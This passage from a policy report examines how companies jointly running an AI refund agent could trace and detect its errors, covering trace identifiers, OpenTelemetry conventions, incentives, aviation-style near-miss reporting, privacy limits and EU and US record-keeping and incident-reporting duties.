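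Finding the cause is harder. The retailer knows the order number, but the vendor files its runs under trace identifiers, so somebody has to search for the right trace. The trace shows that the model ordered an €80 refund after reading a request about one lamp, and it lists the same model name as the week before. Only the model provider knows about the new version, and it doesn't know that refunds are going wrong. The payment firm can confirm that the €80 reached the customer, but its record looks the same as the record of a correct refund for two lamps.

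Sharing can also speed up detection when each company sees too few errors to notice a pattern. Suppose the vendor serves 50 retailers, and an employee at each one checks 10 of the 200 refunds it pays each day. If the new version gets 1% of refunds wrong, a retailer finds its first wrong refund after ten days on average, and may take it for an isolated mistake. Together, the retailers check 500 refunds a day and find about five wrong ones on the first day. If one refund in 1,000 was wrong before the change, they used to find about one every two days, so the vendor would have good reason to suspect a fault. Each retailer only has to send the vendor a daily count of the wrong refunds it finds.

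### Getting an identifier across a company border

Software engineers have a standard way to link the records of one request. The first program creates a trace identifier, a random code of 32 characters, and sends it along with the request. Every program that receives the code stores it with its own records and passes it on. In 2020, the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets web standards, published Trace Context, a common format for passing on the code.

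This works well inside one company, where the same engineers control all the programs. When a request passes to another company, the receiving firm may ignore the code or replace it with a new one, and the standard allows this for security reasons. An outsider who could control a payment firm's tracing might, for example, make it record every request in full and overload its storage. Even if all four companies kept the same code, it would only show which records belong together, and each company would still have to let the others read its records.

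Sampling makes the problem worse. If each of the four companies independently keeps 10% of its records, all four will have a record of the same refund only once in 10,000 cases. Trace Context includes a marker that shows whether the caller is recording the request. If all four companies followed it, they would keep the same 10%, but the first company would decide how much the other three had to store.

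A simpler method is for each company to save the reference numbers used by the companies it deals with directly. The vendor could store the retailer's order number, the payment number and the request number that the model provider returns with each answer. An engineer could then trace the lamp refund by asking one company after another. This needs no new standard, though each company may take days to reply.

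Without a shared reference, the engineer has to match records by time and amount. On a busy day after Christmas, a large retailer's agent might pay one refund a second. If the vendor's clock and the payment firm's clock disagree by up to 30 seconds, about 60 runs could match a given payment. If one refund in 30 is for €80, the amount narrows these down to about two, and the engineer has to read both. Timing is also a problem when several agents work together. Rao and colleagues cite Biswas, who points out that communication delays make it impossible to record every agent's state at the same instant.

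### How far shared formats have got

The companies may also describe the same event differently. One may write the amount as "80.00 EUR" and another as 8000 cents, or they may use local time and universal time. OpenTelemetry's standard field names should remove some of these differences, and its developers have extended them quickly. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists the additions by release. Version 1.39 added conventions for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way for agents to call tools. Version 1.40 added a span for retrieving documents, and version 1.41 added a count of reasoning tokens. In May, there was still no public timeline for declaring any of this stable, and Wang found no official release by late August.

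Two companies can both use OpenTelemetry and still produce records that don't match. According to OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems*, software built on version 1.36 or earlier should keep sending the old fields unless its user asks for the new ones. If the vendor's software still uses the old name for the model-provider field and the retailer's uses the new one, a search under the new name will miss all the vendor's records. The rule keeps alarms that rely on the old names working, but both sets of names will coexist for years as a result.

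Agent protocols solve only part of the problem. MCP standardises how an agent calls a tool and receives the result, and the Agent2Agent protocol, which Google introduced in 2025, does much the same for requests between agents. Both give companies a common place to put an identifier, but neither obliges the company receiving a request to keep a record or show it to anyone.

In July 2026, Srikumar and Nguyen were still calling for a shared trace format that would cover at least which model an agent called, which tools it used and what data it accessed. European standards for high-risk AI are also late, and the EU gave this as one reason for postponing part of its AI law. A participant in workshops that Rao and colleagues held for NIST complained of "a lack of standards to monitor post-deployment monitoring against".

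### Hidden reasoning, changing models and agents without names

Even a perfect format can't supply information that a company withholds. Some model providers give customers only a summary of a model's reasoning, or none of it, partly because competitors could use the full text to train their own models. For the lamp refund, the reasoning might have contained a sentence such as "the instruction says to refund the order, so the amount is €80". With that sentence, the vendor's engineers would have seen the cause at once, but without access to the reasoning they have to test possible causes.

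Model changes are easier to deal with. A vendor can often request a dated version of a model instead of a name that always points to the latest one. It can also run the same 50 test cases every morning and look for changes in the answers. This would probably have caught the lamp fault within a day if one of the cases had been a partial return. However, a dated version doesn't protect the vendor from faults in the servers that run the model. In August 2025, Anthropic's customers had no records of their own showing which servers had handled their requests.

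The payment firm also can't tell who is making a request. The €80 order arrives with the retailer's credentials and would look the same if an employee had typed it. If the firm could recognise the vendor's agent, it could notice that refunds from this agent had risen at 50 retailers on the same morning. Rao and colleagues describe agent identifiers as neither standardised nor mature. They mention a proposal by South and colleagues to add agent credentials to OAuth 2.0, the usual standard for letting one program act on a person's behalf in another. Marking an agent's output is a weaker substitute, since users can easily remove the marks from text.

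### Who pays and who benefits

Even if all the technical problems were solved, the four companies might not want to share their records. Suppose the vendor spends €2,000 a month keeping full records and answering questions about them, and this saves each of its 50 retailers €100 a month in wrong refunds. The retailers together save €5,000, well over the €2,000 cost. But no single retailer would pay €2,000 to save €100, and the vendor gains nothing unless it can charge for the service or has to pay for its agent's mistakes. It could charge each retailer €50 if the retailers believed they would save more than that. One of Rao and colleagues' participants said that without demand from customers there is "no incentive" for them "to pay for the extra feature". An insurer that needs telemetry to set its premiums could change this by making records a condition of cover.

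The NIST workshops brought together about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. Their remarks on visibility and incentives closely match the example. Participants spoke of "information asymmetry in monitoring" and said they couldn't see what outside applications did with their data. Rao and colleagues also cite Bommasani and colleagues, who found that a model's developer doesn't know how people use it unless the deployer monitors that use and shares the information. Participants also mentioned the resources needed for comprehensive monitoring, especially for long agent tasks. The only barrier the report lists under operational monitoring is fragmented logging across distributed infrastructure.

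This is good evidence that practitioners run into these barriers, but it doesn't show how much each one matters. Two reviewers sorted notes of what people said into themes, and nobody measured how often a barrier had stopped a company from sharing. The workshops also took place in April and May 2025, before most of the cases in this report.

The vendor also has reason to keep its traces private because they contain trade secrets: its instructions to the model, the order in which the agent uses its tools, and its attempts to correct errors. A retailer that received thousands of complete traces could use them to build its own agent or give them to a cheaper competitor. The vendor can reduce this risk by sharing the customer's message and the payment order without its own instructions, but in the lamp case that would have left out half of the cause, the instruction to "refund the order".

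Records can also be used as evidence against the company that keeps them. Suppose the vendor's log shows that a monitor flagged several excessive refunds on the second day and that an employee dismissed the alert. If the retailer sues, its lawyers can ask the court for that log, whereas a vendor without a monitor could truthfully say that it had known nothing. But a vendor without records would struggle to defend itself if the real cause was wrong order data from the retailer. Fear of lawsuits may therefore encourage companies to record what their agents did but discourage them from recording what their staff knew, which is often more useful for understanding a delay. OpenAI's account of the alerts its staff had received before the Hugging Face attack is informative because it includes this kind of information, but few companies would volunteer such an account.

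### What aviation does with near misses

A company that catches an excessive refund before paying it has learned something that could help every other user of the same model, but it has little reason to tell them. Participants in the NIST workshops noted a "lack of incentives to report incidents" and said much of the relevant information is proprietary. They also weren't sure where to report a model's behaviour as opposed to an ordinary security flaw. Several public databases collect AI incidents, but each uses its own criteria. Near misses rarely make the news, and participants said the databases depend heavily on news coverage.

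Aviation had a similar problem. In December 1974, an airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach the crew that crashed.

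The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots hesitated to confess mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences. The following year, NASA took over collecting the reports as a neutral party, and the programme became the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA removes names and other identifying details before sharing a report. The FAA doesn't use the reports to punish people, and it generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. This protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes. NASA also sends warnings and publishes a newsletter based on the reports, so pilots can see what comes of them.

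The pilots' reporting system works because pilots gain something by reporting and have little to fear from it. It also works without joined records, because pilots write short accounts of what happened and analysts look for the same hazard across them. A similar body for AI agents could learn a lot from a short report such as "our agent began refunding whole orders on Tuesday, with no change on our side", especially if 20 companies sent similar reports in the same week.

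Some of the conditions that make near-miss reporting work in aviation are harder to reproduce for AI agents. A pilot mainly fears losing her licence, which the FAA can promise not to take. A vendor fears losing customers and being sued. A regulator can't prevent the loss of customers, and it would need new legislation to protect the vendor from lawsuits. Reports are also hard to anonymise when only a handful of companies provide the leading models, since the details would often identify the company. And while a pilot usually knows when she has had a near miss, a company can't report a silent failure it hasn't noticed. Near-miss reports would therefore help most when one company has already detected a fault that many others have not.

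### The case for keeping records apart

Privacy is a good reason for people to want the records kept separate, unlike the barriers described so far, which look like obstacles to remove.

Suppose a customer returns a cot and tells the agent that she has lost her baby. The vendor's trace stores that message. The retailer has her address, the payment firm knows where else she shops, and the model provider may hold the text of her conversations with other companies' agents. She agreed only to a refund and probably doesn't know that two of these companies exist. An identifier shared by all four could link their records into an account of her life that no company had before.

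The records can also show how long each employee took over a difficult case, how often they overruled the agent and what they typed while doing so. An employer that collected the records to find errors could later use them to decide whom to dismiss. Employees who know this may stop overruling the agent, which would make errors harder to find.

A joint store would also be an attractive target, because a thief would need to break into one system instead of four, and the police or an opposing lawyer would need only one court order. A leaked message about a dead child can never be made private again, which is a far worse harm than a €40 loss that the retailer can write off. The argument for preventing irreversible actions therefore applies to collecting such records at all.

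Removing names from records isn't enough to protect users' privacy. Rao and colleagues cite a warning by Chan and colleagues that timestamps and details of an agent's activities can identify its user even when the identifier itself reveals nothing. They also cite Pratt and Tanjaya, who note that companies can't legally share personal data in activity logs without consent, and that promises to business customers may also prevent sharing. EU data protection rules continue to apply to any personal data that companies process under the AI Act, as the amended text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms.

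Companies can reduce the risk in several ways, each of which makes some errors harder to detect. The simplest is minimisation, which means recording only what a known purpose requires. For each refund, the vendor could store the number of items ordered, the number returned, the price and the amount paid. These four numbers are enough to detect the lamp error, and they don't include anything a grieving customer wrote. But they would not be enough to detect a fault nobody anticipated, such as an agent promising customers a discount they aren't entitled to.

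Redaction keeps the text but replaces names, addresses and card numbers before storage. It can miss sensitive content, because the message about the baby might not contain a name. It can also remove too much. If it deletes every number, "one of the 2 lamps" loses the detail that shows the refund was wrong.

Short retention limits how much a thief can steal, but it also destroys evidence of slow failures. If OpenAI had deleted everything after 30 days, it would probably never have found the Medicare breach. One compromise is to delete the text after 30 days and keep the basic fields longer, though those fields alone might not have revealed the breach.

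The last method is aggregate analysis, in which analysts see only totals or summaries. Anthropic's tool Clio summarises how people use Claude without showing analysts individual conversations. Its developers describe a trade-off between privacy and detail. Suppose a similar tool hides any group of fewer than 20 cases so that nobody can identify a person. If the lamp fault produces two wrong refunds a day at each retailer, it stays hidden for ten days in one retailer's data but shows up on the first day in data pooled from 50 retailers, which contains 100 cases a day. Each retailer still needs its own records to correct the refunds, because the totals don't show which customers received too much.

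The four companies could probably get most of the benefit of joined records by sharing totals to detect faults and single cases to diagnose them. The retailers would send daily counts, and once the counts suggested a fault, the vendor would look up a few runs by order number and send the relevant requests to the model provider. No company would have to copy all its records to another. This arrangement would miss some problems that pooled records could reveal, such as a fraudster who makes one small false claim at each of 30 retailers. Srikumar and Nguyen want a shared format to specify from the start what companies record, who can read it and how long they keep it, which would be much easier than adding these limits later.

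### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act imposes its main record-keeping duties on high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, education or access to essential services. The bank's loan agent described earlier is probably high-risk, because the Act's list includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness, but the refund agent probably isn't. The Act calls the company that develops such a system the provider and the organisation that uses it the deployer.

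The EU postponed many of these duties in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, published as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*. Its preamble, reproduced in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, attributes the postponement to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. In the table, "high-risk dates" means 2 December 2027 for systems in the sensitive areas listed above, and 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products such as medical devices. The last two rows cover US state laws.

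| Duty | Applies from | What it can shorten |
|---|---|---|
| Systems must be able to log events automatically | High-risk dates | Finding the cause, and detection if someone reads the logs |
| Deployers must monitor the system and keep logs for at least six months | High-risk dates | Detection |
| Providers and their suppliers must agree in writing on information and access | High-risk dates | Finding the cause across companies |
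| Providers must monitor the system after sale | 2 August 2026 | Detection |
| EU: providers must report serious incidents within 15 days, or sooner in some cases | 2 August 2026 | Reporting |
| California: developers of the most advanced models must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 1 January 2026 | Reporting |
| New York: a similar duty, within 72 hours | 1 January 2027 | Reporting |

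Under the Future of Life Institute's *Article 12*, a high-risk system must allow automatic logging throughout its lifetime. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, the logs must help people identify risks and support monitoring by both the provider and the deployer. But the article doesn't set a common format or require companies to share an identifier, so four companies could all comply and still be unable to match their records.

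IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, points out that deployers have to keep logs only "to the extent those logs are under their control". A bank that rents its loan agent from a vendor may control very few. The vendor has to keep the logs it controls, so the records should still exist, but the bank would have to ask for them.

The rule on suppliers comes closest to requiring companies to join their records. The provider of a high-risk system and the company that supplies its model, tools or services must set out in a written agreement what information and technical access the provider needs to comply with the Act. Under the Omnibus, breaching this duty can also lead to a fine. A vendor could use the rule to demand notice of model changes, which would have helped with the lamp refund if the rule had covered that case. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, unless they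 supply a general-purpose AI model.

Of these duties, the deployer's is the most likely to shorten the delay in detecting errors, because it requires someone to watch the system while it runs. The text from Mishcon de Reya also requires deployers to stop using a system that they have reason to think presents a risk. If they identify a serious incident, they must first tell the provider, which is the company best able to repair the fault. The European Commission's *Article 26* summarises a further duty to inform workers and their representatives when an employer uses such a system at work, but this doesn't in itself limit what the employer does with the logs.

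Digital Policy Alert lists the duties to monitor systems after sale and to report incidents as applying since 2 August 2026, and the Omnibus didn't postpone them. It did postpone the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, so both duties probably have little practical effect before December 2027. Systems already on the market by then will come under the Act only if their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The Commission has until September 2027 to publish its template for a monitoring plan. Its final guidance on incident reports was due in August 2025 but had not appeared when the Future of Privacy Forum reviewed the timeline in summer 2026.

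All the reporting deadlines start when the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident. The European Commission's *Article 73* sets the limit at 15 days for a serious incident, 10 days if someone has died, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The company may send an incomplete report first and finish it later. Where other laws already require equivalent reports, as they do for much critical infrastructure, the Commission's draft guidance would limit reports under the AI Act to violations of fundamental rights, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins.

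The Medicare case shows that such deadlines do little to help a company detect a breach sooner. A 15-day limit would have cut the 83 days before OpenAI told Australia to 69, and a 72-hour limit would have cut them to 57. Neither would have changed the 54 days OpenAI may have taken to notice the breach. The Australian agency would have detected the breach earlier if OpenAI had reported it earlier. But these laws require reports to public authorities, and other companies that use the same model may hear nothing.

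Reporting deadlines that start when a company becomes aware of an incident also put careful companies at a disadvantage. A developer that reads its records closely will find more incidents than one that rarely looks, and so will have more reports to file. The EU's monitoring duties should partly correct this once they take full effect, because a provider that hasn't looked for incidents will then be breaching those duties.
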